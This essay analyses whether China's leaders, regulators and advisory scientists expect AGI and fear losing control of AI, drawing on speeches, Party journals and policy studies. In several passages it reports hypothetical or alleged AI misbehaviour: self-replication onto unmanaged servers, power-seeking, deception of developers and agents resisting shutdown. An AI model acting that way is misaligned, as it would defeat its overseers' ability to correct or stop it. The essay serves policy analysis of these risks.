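In the speech, Xi gives two examples of how China's circumstances are changing: AI and the shrinking and ageing population. He says such factors are closely connected but doesn't explain how, and he doesn't suggest that machines might replace the missing workers. Trivium China's *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026) took the main message of the speech to be the one in its title.

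Ten days later Xi spoke to the Politburo about "future industries". The full Chinese government text names six priorities for the next five years:

- quantum technology
- biomanufacturing
- hydrogen and fusion energy
- brain-computer interfaces
- embodied intelligence
- sixth-generation mobile networks

General AI is missing from the list, although the industry ministry had put it on its own list of four future industries in 2023. The leadership may regard AI as an existing industry with its own programme, AI Plus. That would explain why chatbots are not on the list, but it is less convincing for AGI, because nobody has built it yet and anyone who expects it would surely consider it the most important future industry.

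Xi's advice on pace supports the same conclusion. He told officials to start with what is easy and near, then move on to what is difficult and distant (先易后难、由近及远), and to stop local governments from copying one another's projects and wasting money. He did call for "extraordinary measures", but for technologies that foreign governments can cut off, which mainly reflects a worry about dependence.

### Li Qiang, Ding Xuexiang and Yin Hejun

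Li Qiang, whose government has to carry all this out, talks about AI mostly as something to be put to use. On 11 February 2026 he led a State Council study session on AI. According to the council's summary, he asked for large-scale commercial applications, better coordination of data, computing power and electricity, and forward-looking plans for "new technologies and pathways". That phrase resembles the Five-Year Plan's line a month later about exploring paths to general AI, but Li did not say what the pathways were meant to achieve.

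His annual work reports to the legislature have a similar emphasis. The 2024 report introduced the slogan "AI Plus", and the 2025 report promised wider use of large models, along with AI-equipped phones, computers and robots.

Li used more dramatic language at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. He said that AI and the internet had set off a "systemic transformation" and that people must not become "mere appendages of technology", according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). The second phrase could express a worry that machines will overtake people, but Marx described the factory worker as an appendage of the machine in the nineteenth century, and a Communist premier could borrow the image without having any view on AGI.

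Ding Xuexiang's views matter more than his rank suggests because he heads the Party commission closest to AI research. In early 2025, as American companies were announcing enormous investments in computing power, he said that China would not blindly follow trends. "Trend" would be an odd word for those investments if he believed they would produce superintelligence within a few years. But he could have been trying to reassure foreigners, or to prepare Chinese listeners for China's inability to buy enough advanced chips to keep up. The remark is therefore only weak evidence against the fourth level of belief.

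Yin Hejun's ministry advises the leadership on where science is going, so he is the minister one would most expect to raise AGI. In his essay, written around 2024 for a magazine overseen by the internet regulator, he called AI the "largest variable in the restructuring of overall national competitiveness" and a new focus of competition between great powers. No Chinese official has stated the second level more plainly. Yin also wrote that poor governance should not be allowed to suppress innovation. He mentioned general AI a few times, mostly in connection with language models, but did not develop the idea. If he thought human-level AI was close, he had an obvious opportunity to tell the magazine's readers, who work on technology policy.

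### Trump's word for AI

After talks with Xi, Donald Trump wrote on social media on 25 September 2026 that the Chinese leader seemed to agree that AI was badly named and should be called "superintelligence". UDN's *川普：美中會談成果豐碩 習近平認同AI改名「超級智慧」* reported the post, which is Trump's account of the conversation and does not quote Xi.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded the next day that China took the American position seriously and respected Washington's choice of words, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The reply politely avoided both adopting "superintelligence" and contradicting Trump. The spokesperson went on to use "artificial intelligence".

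Even if Xi had plainly agreed with Trump, that would have told us little about whether he expects superintelligence, because Trump was proposing a new name for existing technology, not forecasting AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the other leaders that Americans had invented superintelligence and that it was already "unleashing extraordinary prosperity", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

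Xi, who chaired the meeting, had spoken the day before about cooperation in "the digital economy and artificial intelligence" and about turning innovation into growth, according to AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*.

### Does "revolution" already imply AGI?

Some analysts think Xi has been talking about AGI all along without using the term. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest case. It notes that the 2017 plan included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" in its definition of new-generation AI. Xi used the term "new-generation AI" in speeches in 2018 and 2025, each time asking for breakthroughs in basic theory. On this reading, Xi presupposed AGI in 2018 and, after DeepSeek's success, tacitly accepted in 2025 that China could reach it.

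I don't think the argument works as it stands. "New-generation AI" was a label for the whole field, including face recognition and self-driving cars, so asking for more of it doesn't mean asking for everything on the list. The phrase from the 2017 plan is also ambiguous in Chinese (通用人工智能数学模型与理论), because "general" can describe the mathematical models instead of the intelligence. And a country can want breakthroughs in theory because it is behind, which is the reason Xi gave in 2025.

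The Jamestown Foundation is right that Xi has never treated applications as a substitute for frontier research, a point that people who call China's policy "pragmatic" tend to skip. He asked for both in each of the two speeches. His words therefore leave room for AGI, and officials who want to pursue it can quote him, but the speeches don't show that he expects it.

Calling AI a revolution does not show that a leader expects it to transform human life, let alone that he expects AGI, because "a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation" (新一轮科技革命和产业变革) is a stock Party phrase. Xi opened his January 2026 speech on future industries with it, and that speech covered fusion power and mobile networks as well as robots. When he compares AI with something specific, he chooses earlier inventions that made people more productive. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping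 at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) named the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He also asked how humans should get along with "thinking machines", which is the nearest he has come in public to the third level.

These comparisons don't show whether Xi expects AGI, because people who do expect it also often compare AI to the industrial revolution.

### Could the leaders be hiding what they think?

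Xi might privately believe in superintelligence, and he would have reasons not to say so. AFP reported that the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit. If Xi declared a race to superintelligence, he would give Washington a better argument for tightening those limits again, and he would frighten many Chinese workers.

Official summaries leave things out. Two of Xi's speeches from January 2026 can be compared with their summaries because *Qiushi* later printed fuller texts. CCTV's 20 January report, *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), mentioned a "new round of technological revolution" among the factors changing China's situation. The later text shows that Xi had named AI as the leading example.

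The gap between the summary and the full text is wider for the speech of 30 January. In the summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials to guard against "related risks". In the full text, he specifies these risks, including technology going out of control. The summary also omits his six priority fields and his complaint about burning money.

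So the April 2025 summary could also be missing something. But in January the editors had mostly held back detail and caution, and neither of the fuller texts predicts human-level AI. This is only a partial test, since someone prepared those texts for publication too.

Describing AI as human-level or superhuman does not seem to be forbidden. Yu Xiaohui, the head of a Chinese government research institute, wrote in *Qiushi* in May 2026 that AI had reached "human-level" or even "superhuman" performance in some fields and was moving towards "self-evolution". The leadership would probably not have allowed this in its own theoretical journal if it were trying to suppress such ideas.

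Hiding the belief would also make it harder to act on. The ministers and provincial leaders who heard Xi in January 2026 would have to find the land, power and money for a sprint to superintelligence, and he told them not to rush or overbuild. Officials take such instructions seriously, particularly during a campaign against vanity projects like the one under way that year. Xi could have given a few trusted people different orders, but he would still have been slowing down the rest of the system to protect a secret, which would be peculiar if he thought he had only a few years.

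I think it's more likely that the top leaders have not settled on a view. They are mostly in their sixties and seventies, they get conflicting advice, and the Five-Year Plan doesn't require them to decide whether AGI is coming in 2030 or 2060. Xi's speeches are roughly what we'd expect from a leader who hasn't made up his mind, but also from one who has considered AGI and dismissed it, so we can't tell from the public texts which is true.

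## Do Chinese officials fear losing control of AI?

Some Chinese officials do fear losing control of AI, and have said so in writing. In 2025 China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might one day compete with humanity for control, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI must always stay under human control. But senior security officials write in more detail about the danger that AI will weaken the Communist Party's hold on the country and the danger that the United States will use its lead in AI against China.

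These fears are easy to mix up because officials use the same words for all of them. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so "AI *anquan*" can refer to a runaway machine or to a leaked state secret. Three invented cases show the difference:

- **Humanity loses control.** An AI agent copies itself onto servers that its developers don't manage, and nobody can shut it down.
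- **The Party loses control.** Someone uses AI to flood Douyin with convincing fake videos of a Politburo member.
- **A foreign country gains an advantage.** An American model finds a flaw in the software of a Chinese power grid before Chinese engineers do.

The policies officials support are often the best clue to what they fear most. An official who worried mostly about runaway AI would want tests and limits on the most capable models, and would want rival countries to be careful too. Worry about the Party's position leads to censorship and monitoring, while worry about the United States is a reason to develop AI faster. These fears overlap because the Party would also lose power if people lost control of AI. An official could therefore take runaway AI seriously purely to protect the Party.

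### The regulator's warning

The plainest official warning about runaway AI is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) updates every year. In the 2025 version, the CAC wrote that AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" (Wall Street Journal report, carried in Mint, 2026). The CAC said AI could then acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself and develop self-awareness, which might lead it to seek power and compete with humanity for control.

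Many Western safety researchers describe a similar sequence. An AI system that obtained its own computing power would no longer depend on its developer's, and its copies would survive if the developer switched off the original. These researchers would often leave out self-awareness, because a system without it could still resist being switched off just to finish its task.

The passage fits the third level of belief, that AI can reach human level, since a machine could hardly compete with humanity for control if it were much less capable than people. It doesn't show the fourth level, because the regulator wrote "in the future" and "may", and the passage gives no date. Regulators also routinely list dangers they consider remote.

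The regulator published the next version on 14 September 2026. According to Mint, it described AI as already beginning to carry out tasks for people, interact with the physical world and engage in deception. Deception matters because developers who test a model before release rely on it to behave the same way afterwards.

Samm Sacks (2026), a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, discussed what appears to be the same document in a column for the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. She attributes it to China's main standards body and says it was meant to address recent incidents, including AI agents that resisted attempts to shut them down. She also describes a report on frontier AI risks, linked to the CAC and published the same month. The risks it covers range from attacks on energy, transport and health care to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent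 AI. Its proposals include evaluating systems before release and monitoring them afterwards. Sacks writes that a reader could at first mistake it for an American or European memo on AI safety.

People close to the regulator warn more strongly about losing control of AI than China's top leaders do in public. The CAC's warning carries more weight than one expert's opinion, but the framework is much less authoritative than a Politburo readout, and an agency can easily add a risk to a long list.

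### Xi's four questions

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 by putting four questions to the world. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜中國AI的開放邏輯* (2026) gives them in Chinese:

1. When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?
2. When algorithms take part in decisions, how can safety be guaranteed?
3. When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
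4. When the gap keeps widening, how can everyone benefit?

He also said, in the translation that Mint quotes, "We should ensure that AI is always under human control." Nobody in China outranks him, so this statement carries more authority than anything in the regulator's framework, but it is much less specific. A leader might say it because he fears that machines will seize power, or because he thinks a doctor should check an AI system's diagnosis and an officer should approve its targets.

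Xi then asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, which Mint reads as a criticism of the American ban on exporting the best AI chips to China. Although he raised the question about thinking machines first, he expressed the fear of foreign advantage more concretely, because that complaint had an obvious target, unlike his remark about human control.

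State media treated the four questions in a similar way. The HK01 article is a reprint from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster. It said the industry was speeding towards AGI (通用人工智能) but didn't describe this as a danger, and asked only whether the technology would bring growth to every country. On Xi's question about safety, the article criticised countries that ban one another's models and argued that keeping foreign technology out would not stop the risks from crossing borders. It proposed that countries test systems together and jointly work out who is accountable. The NDRC, the economic planning agency, released an action plan at the conference with a similar section on sharing safety information and cooperating in emergencies.

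On 22 July, *People's Daily*'s overseas edition took the question about thinking machines more literally and interviewed Zhu Konglin, a professor of AI at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. He said that today's models and agents can produce outputs whose logic people can't fully predict, and he wanted a red line requiring AI to always serve people and never dominate them. Li Dehao, who heads a digital industry institute in Guangdong, pointed out that some businesses were starting to give agents long-term goals, such as running an operation by themselves and continually bringing in revenue.

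Li's example is close to the regulator's worry, because an agent with a standing order to earn money has a reason to gather resources and keep running. Zhu also raised more ordinary concerns about people's fear that AI will replace them and about who is responsible when a machine makes a bad decision. The main fear in the interview is that people will lose control, though mostly over their work and decisions. Both men were speaking as experts, not for the leadership.

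### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence service. His article on AI risk appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the internet regulator's magazine. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* and the Hong Kong news service etnet both list its six risks:

1. **Political security.** "Hostile forces" can use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated commenters to mass-produce political rumours cheaply. Chen calls this "cognitive war" (认知战) and a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.
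2. **Cyberattacks.** AI makes it faster and cheaper to find flaws in software and write malicious code. Chen gives two American models as examples, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. **Leaks.** Chinese users are typing sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. **Monopoly.** "Relevant countries" use export controls, blacklists and closed systems to hold others back in the name of national security.
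5. **Social governance.** Law and ethics lag behind the technology. Algorithms can amplify prejudice, and it can be unclear who is responsible for an automated decision.
6. **War.** Whoever has the better algorithms for sensing, judging and striking will hold the initiative on the battlefield. Chen says the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel showed AI moving from a supporting part to a key one.

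In nearly all of Chen's cases, a person or a government uses AI to do harm. The social governance risk comes closest to a machine causing trouble by itself, but by that he means bias and legal responsibility. None of his cases is the danger the regulator had described a year earlier, of an AI that copies itself and competes with humanity.

The article discusses the Party's control first and gives the most space to foreign advantage. Its discussion of cyberattacks, leaks, monopoly and war is mainly about what other countries could do to China. Chen calls AI the main battlefield of global technology competition (全球科技競爭的主戰場), in HK01's wording. He wants China to seize the opportunities as well as guard against the risks, and he calls for firm Party leadership, better early warning and a platform for supervising AI safety.

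Chen's article gives only a partial view of what the leadership fears, because an intelligence minister's job is to find spies, leaks and subversion. But he wasn't writing only for his own ministry. According to *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French review Le Grand Continent, he invoked Xi's official thinking on cyber power and reused language from the July speech in Shanghai. The commentary concludes that the Party worries most about what AI could do to its control of politics.

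Fear of foreign advantage shaped Chinese policy earlier in 2026. Mint reports that Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August the start-up Z.ai said it had done so. The push suggests that officials feared foreign advantage more than losing human control of such models, since building another one would increase the risk of losing control.

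Fu Xiaoqiang's views are close to Chen's. Fu is president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute linked to the intelligence services. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he wrote on the front page of *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, on 26 November that institutions lag behind technology. He worried that deepfakes and manipulation could erode public trust, change people's emotional state and interfere with government decisions.

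Fu told officials to prepare for the worst, but he proposed using more AI to protect the country. He wants a national network that would combine data from many state bodies and use AI to watch for technological, financial and biological threats in real time. If he thought advanced AI might turn on its operators, he would presumably hesitate to build it into the country's security system. Fu also wants stronger central Party leadership over national security and less dependence on foreign technology, so his main concern in the article is the Party's control, followed closely by foreign advantage.

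### A machine or a new species?

On 16 November 2026, the Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay in which the philosopher Zhou Guoping asked whether AI is a machine that people made or an alien new species that nature created through human hands. He thinks the answer depends on whether AI can be conscious. He leans towards the view that consciousness needs a biological body and sees no clear sign of consciousness in AI so far, so he concludes that AI is a machine.

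Zhou writes that AI has a clear advantage in any knowledge or skill that can be turned into data and computation, including most physical and mental labour. This is close to a description of AGI. But Zhou doesn't think AI can produce a Newton, an Einstein or a Shakespeare, because it doesn't question the consensus. If AI had existed in Galileo's time, he says, it would have insisted that the sun goes round the Earth and found Galileo guilty.

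The prospect doesn't frighten him. He ends with Marx's idea that real freedom begins where necessary labour stops, and suggests AI could help bring this about by taking over most work. His main warning is that people who can't learn for themselves will be dominated by AI.

People could still lose control of AI, as the regulator worries, even if Zhou is right that it will never be conscious. A system doesn't need feelings to deceive its developers or copy itself.

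In another article, published in June 2026 in *Hongqi Wengao*, *Qiushi*'s sister journal, Yang Jianlei treated fear of AI as a problem in itself. He wrote that AI is neither a mysterious "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box, and that both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms are confusions that could lead to strategic misjudgement. He then turned to China's strengths in AI and its dependence on foreign chips, which suggests that he sees foreign advantage as the more serious danger.

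On 15 July, two days before Xi spoke in Shanghai, *Qiushi* published a commentary headlined "Let technology always remain a human tool" (让技术永远成为人的工具). It was signed Wen Ping (文平), a pen name used for commentary. Party publications often use such names for articles that give an institution's view rather than one writer's, so this is better evidence of the journal's own view than Zhou's essay is. The headline is close to what Xi then said about human control. But "tool" is also a standard Marxist description of technology, and the authors may have wanted to reassure readers that machines won't push them aside.

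*Qiushi* also reportedly carried a more alarming article in mid-November 2026, about a *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) and human survival. The usual translation would be "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in ability that could follow if AI systems began to improve themselves. But *baofa* is also an everyday word for an outbreak or a burst, and Chinese writers use it for booming markets. It is unclear from the phrase alone whether the author meant AI that builds better AI or a surge of new products.

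The byline would matter just as much. A warning about human survival would be the strongest sign yet that runaway AI worries people near the top if it appeared under a commentary pen name or a leader's name. If it appeared under a scholar's name, it would mainly show that the editors allow such warnings, and they printed Zhou's much calmer essay in the same month. The author's proposals would also be revealing, because limiting the most powerful models would require China to give something up, while more Party leadership would not.

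### Answering American calls to slow down

Chinese readers already knew that some Americans thought AI might kill everyone. The authorities evidently didn't consider the idea too dangerous to print, since on 10 September 2026 the state news site Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade if it got out of control. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

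Chinese officials' tone changed when Americans proposed slowing AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and that the United States should keep its limits on chip exports and take other steps to slow China. Two days later, according to Mint, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival.

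The CAC published its new framework, which warns about deceptive AI, on the same day. That warning is compatible with the spokesman's answer, because a Chinese official could believe that AI might escape human control and still distrust a slowdown proposed by an American who also wanted to restrict China's chips. The answer shows that Beijing would not accept a slowdown on American terms, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous Chinese officials think AI is.

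Official media allow people to argue for slower AI development. The scientist Zeng Yi told People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down a little and get safety right than to rush towards superintelligence. The interviewer had just accused some developed countries of pressing the accelerator to the floor. This makes a call for caution easier to print because it puts most of the blame on other countries.

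*Global Times* was still mocking American worries in late November. A New York Times opinion article had predicted that China would soon have an AI "freak-out" of its own and clamp down on its companies. The newspaper replied in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* that Americans were the ones panicking, partly because China kept advancing despite American restrictions. The reply called public discussion in China "clear-eyed", denied that development there was unchecked, and focused throughout on the contest with the United States. It was written in English for foreigners, so it is much better evidence of how Beijing wants to look than of what officials say to one another.

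Chinese officials might also be less afraid because researchers in China have seen less dangerous behaviour from AI. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at Oxford, told Mint that American laboratories are further ahead, so their staff may see more of it. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of studying how AI affects society. If she is right about the American laboratories, Chinese fears should grow as Chinese models improve. The regulator's shift in 2026, from future dangers to deception in the present, would be an early example.

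In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) found that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and the desire for technological progress.

### What Trump and Xi agreed to discuss

Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The centre has run unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019, with fourteen rounds held by June 2026. Xiao Qian, a researcher at the centre, wrote in the report that most observers had been watching tariffs, trade and chips before the summit, and argued that the two countries shouldn't neglect AI safety.

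The leaders met again in September. Axios reported that the United States then announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Express Tribune reported that the Chinese statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". That fits the foreign ministry's polite refusal to use Trump's new word for AI.

An incident channel would be useful both to officials who fear runaway AI and to those who fear only the United States. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and began attacking Chinese hospitals, Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack by the American government. China's agreement to talk therefore doesn't show which danger worries its officials more. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump and Xi spoke publicly about AI mainly as a source of prosperity and growth.

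### Which fears have become rules?

China's binding rules also suggest that officials fear the Party losing control. Sacks explains that since 2023, AI services for the public must follow "core socialist values" and must not be used to incite people against the state. Companies register their algorithms with the regulator for review before launch. The review, which can delay a product, is mainly to check that their models comply with censorship.

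Sacks argues that many Western commentators are wrong to stop there. New rules on companion chatbots address the risk of self-harm and suicide, and some companies were so unsure how to comply that they removed their AI agents from app stores. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable when those systems injure people or damage property. Other courts have sided with workers who lost their jobs to AI. Sacks notes that these protections also serve the Party, which needs to seem responsive to the public to keep its authority. Taxi drivers in Wuhan got the leadership's attention when they protested against Baidu's driverless cars.

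Officials have been less strict about the risk of losing control of AI than about chatbot launches. The September report on frontier risks only recommends evaluations before release, continued monitoring and safety checks, whereas a company must register a chatbot before launching it in China.

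## What do the scientists who advise the government believe?

Most of the prominent scientists who advise China's government and whose views are public think AI can reach human level. Several have warned that people could lose control of it. They rarely say this will happen within years, though.

These scientists lecture the Politburo, run state laboratories and write for Party newspapers, so powerful people hear their views. It is much harder to find out whether those views change what the powerful do.

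### How ideas reach the leadership

China's top leaders don't invent AI policy by themselves. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, worked backwards from two early Chinese rules on algorithms to find out where each requirement came from. He describes four layers that shape a policy:

1. **Events and conditions**, such as a new technology or a scandal, create a need for it.
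2. **Xi's worldview and Party ideology** limit which answers are acceptable.
3. **The "world of ideas"** supplies proposals. Academics, journalists and policy researchers argue there, and companies lobby.
4. **The bureaucracy** drafts the rules.

Sheehan thinks the world of ideas often matters most. In 2020 a Chinese magazine drew on research by Chinese sociologists to describe how delivery companies' algorithms exploited and endangered riders. The article caused an outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for these workers to a rule originally meant to control news feeds. Technology companies also persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more ominous "deepfakes".

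Both of Sheehan's cases concern consumer apps, and protecting delivery riders cost the state very little. A national push for AGI would need chips, electricity and money that only senior leaders can commit, so scholars might have less say over it.

Scientists can reach those leaders in several ways:

- **Politburo lectures.** Gao Wen lectured at the study session on AI in 2018 and Zheng Nanning at the one in April 2025. The official accounts don't include the lectures.
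- **Advisory bodies.** Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, advises the State Council from outside. Other experts sit on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a large national body that gives advice but can't pass laws.
- **State laboratories.** Gao, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen each run or chair one, so they can start research as well as recommend it.
- **Party newspapers.** Lower-level officials treat prominent articles as a signal of what to work on. Sheehan warns that some articles prepare the ground for a policy, while others explain a decision the Party has already made.
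- **Unofficial dialogues with foreigners.** Tsinghua's talks with the Brookings Institution are one example, and Chinese participants can pass on what they hear.

In February 2025 some of the best-connected advisers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains what it does, based on dozens of interviews. Its leading figures include Xue, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

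Unlike the British and American institutes, which test advanced models, CnAISDA mostly represents China abroad. It shows few signs of taking on testing, although several of its member institutions run tests of their own. Singer and colleagues find its claim of government support credible but can't determine its exact relationship with the government. They suspect that officials backed it mainly to give China a part in international talks. One surprising member is a research institute under the industry ministry with little history in AI safety, which may be there to argue for economic development.

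### What seven of them have said

The table shows the highest of the four levels of belief that each scientist's public statements support.

| Scientist | Position | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen | Politburo lecturer, 2018; director of Peng Cheng Laboratory | 3 |
| Zheng Nanning | Politburo lecturer, 2025; professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University | 1 |
| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence | 3 |
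| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | 3 |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | 3 |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua professor; leading figure in CnAISDA | 3, close to 4 |
| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 3 |

The Politburo's two lecturers seem to differ. Gao's remark about "strong" AI in *People's Daily* in February 2025 puts him at the third level, because researchers generally use the term for machines with human-like general intelligence. In 2021 he and Huang had written a paper with five others on the security risks of AGI. It warned that people might be unable to understand such a system or control its "consciousness". Logogram finds the paper muddled. It recommends evolutionary algorithms as a way to give AGI human values, then says in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult.

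Zheng is known for "hybrid-augmented intelligence", which builds human judgement into AI systems. In a 2017 paper on the idea, he and his co-authors wrote that machines can't completely replace people, however intelligent they become. A Politburo member who learned about AI from Zheng might well want tools that help people work, and Xi did ask for applications at that session. But Xi had been asking for them since 2018, so the organisers may have picked Zheng because his views suited a message they had already chosen.

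Huang is the most enthusiastic of the seven about superintelligence. In his 2015 article on a "superbrain", he listed AI's potential to improve itself as one reason it could overtake us. He hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that we might meet "angels or devils". In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can, orders of magnitude faster, and wondered what would be left for us.

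Huang's forecast describes superintelligence, but its date in the 2040s makes it easy for a government to wait. An official who accepts that date can spend this decade on factories and hospitals without contradicting the forecast.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of the AI field in China, said at a conference in 2022 that he and his colleagues had already lost control of robots, while the machines were still rudimentary. They had once expected this to happen only when robots approached human intelligence. He meant that neural networks are hard to explain and easy to fool. He has also said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang is chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress these problems.

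Zhou says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He introduced it soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph. Logogram suspects that METR's graph influenced him. Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

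Yao comes closest to the fourth level. In May 2024 he was a co-author, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, of *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* in *Science*. They wrote that people should take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical fields within this decade or the next. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten could endorse that statement, so it doesn't show that Yao considers superintelligence likely.

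Zeng made his call to slow down a little in a February 2026 interview, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). In it, he describes AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and superintelligence as something like a living being that surpasses people in every respect. Developers currently teach models human values largely by having people rate the models' answers. Zeng expects this to fail with a superintelligence because people wouldn't understand many of its thoughts. He would like it to develop its own empathy and moral intuition. He doesn't say when he expects superintelligence to arrive.

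Chinese scientists as a whole are probably less worried than this group, because Logogram chose Huang, Zhou and Zhang partly for being so vocal about safety. Scientists who think AGI is nonsense have little reason to give speeches about its dangers, so they were less likely to be chosen.

### Routes to AGI besides large language models

State-funded Chinese institutes also build large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text across enormous amounts of data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng works, helped develop one called Zidong Taichu. But several of these institutes doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI, and they are trying at least three other approaches.

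**Brain-inspired AI** copies features of the brain. Some researchers at the Institute of Automation work on spiking neural networks, in which an artificial neuron fires a pulse only once enough input has built up, as a real neuron does. They hope machines built this way will learn more like people. Huang has considered going much further and reproducing the brain's workings in hardware or simulation.

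**Causal AI** is designed to learn what makes things happen. A barometer usually falls before a storm, so a system trained only on patterns can use one to predict rain. But it might not learn that pushing the needle back up won't stop the rain. Zhou's laboratory uses this distinction in a safety plan, in which a model progresses from imitating approved behaviour to reflecting on what its actions would cause.

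**Embodied AI** learns by acting in a real or simulated world. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), sums up his approach as "small data, big tasks". He is developing a simulated child called Tong Tong. He says she began in one small room with a few toys, then moved to an apartment with a washing machine and a simulated family, and later to a kindergarten and a town.

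In an interview published in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu said that most companies that talk about AGI use the term to raise money and haven't done deep research on it. He has an interest in saying so, since his own institute has AGI in its name and depends on the state believing in a different method. Still, he is an example of a Chinese scientist who wants AGI very much but sees no point in a race to train the largest language model.

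### Do research papers prove a national goal?

Two studies from Georgetown's CSET make the fullest case that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. The 2023 study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. The researchers listed a dozen topics they thought could lead to AGI, such as memory, reasoning, robots that learn from their surroundings, and brain-like chips. They searched for Chinese papers on these topics, had an expert judge them, and looked up the most promising authors to find more papers.

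The final set contained 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Gao, Huang and Zeng were among the ten names that appeared most often. The researchers concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine.

The study shows that many able people in China work on hard problems connected with general intelligence. It can't show what share of Chinese AI research this work makes up, because the team deliberately excluded thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars and face recognition. The team also didn't compare China with other countries. The same search would presumably find many papers on robot learning and memory from British universities, but few people would conclude that Britain had a national plan for AGI. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce the expert's choices.

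One of the study's main figures may also be too high. The study attributes 587 papers, or 70% of the total, to five institutions in Beijing, but it adds up the institutions' separate counts, so a paper with authors at two of them is counted twice. Two of the five, the Institute of Automation and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, have close ties, so the real share could be a good deal lower.

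The study's evidence about institutions is stronger. In October 2022, BIGAI became the host of a "National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence". By giving the laboratory this status, the state showed that it wants the research done, at least as one project among many.

The second study, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), uses Chinese news reports, government notices and institutes' websites to describe two projects in the inland city of Wuhan. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI platform" to spread AI through the city's industry. In November 2022 Peking University's side set up a second institute, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

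The simulator is meant to contain millions of simulated people interacting in a virtual city, where officials could test a policy and see its effects. It also uses data about real individuals and public services, and Zhu said in October 2024 that it could monitor population movements and give early warnings. Hannas and colleagues think its developers want the system to improve with use and grow into AGI while it helps run the real city.

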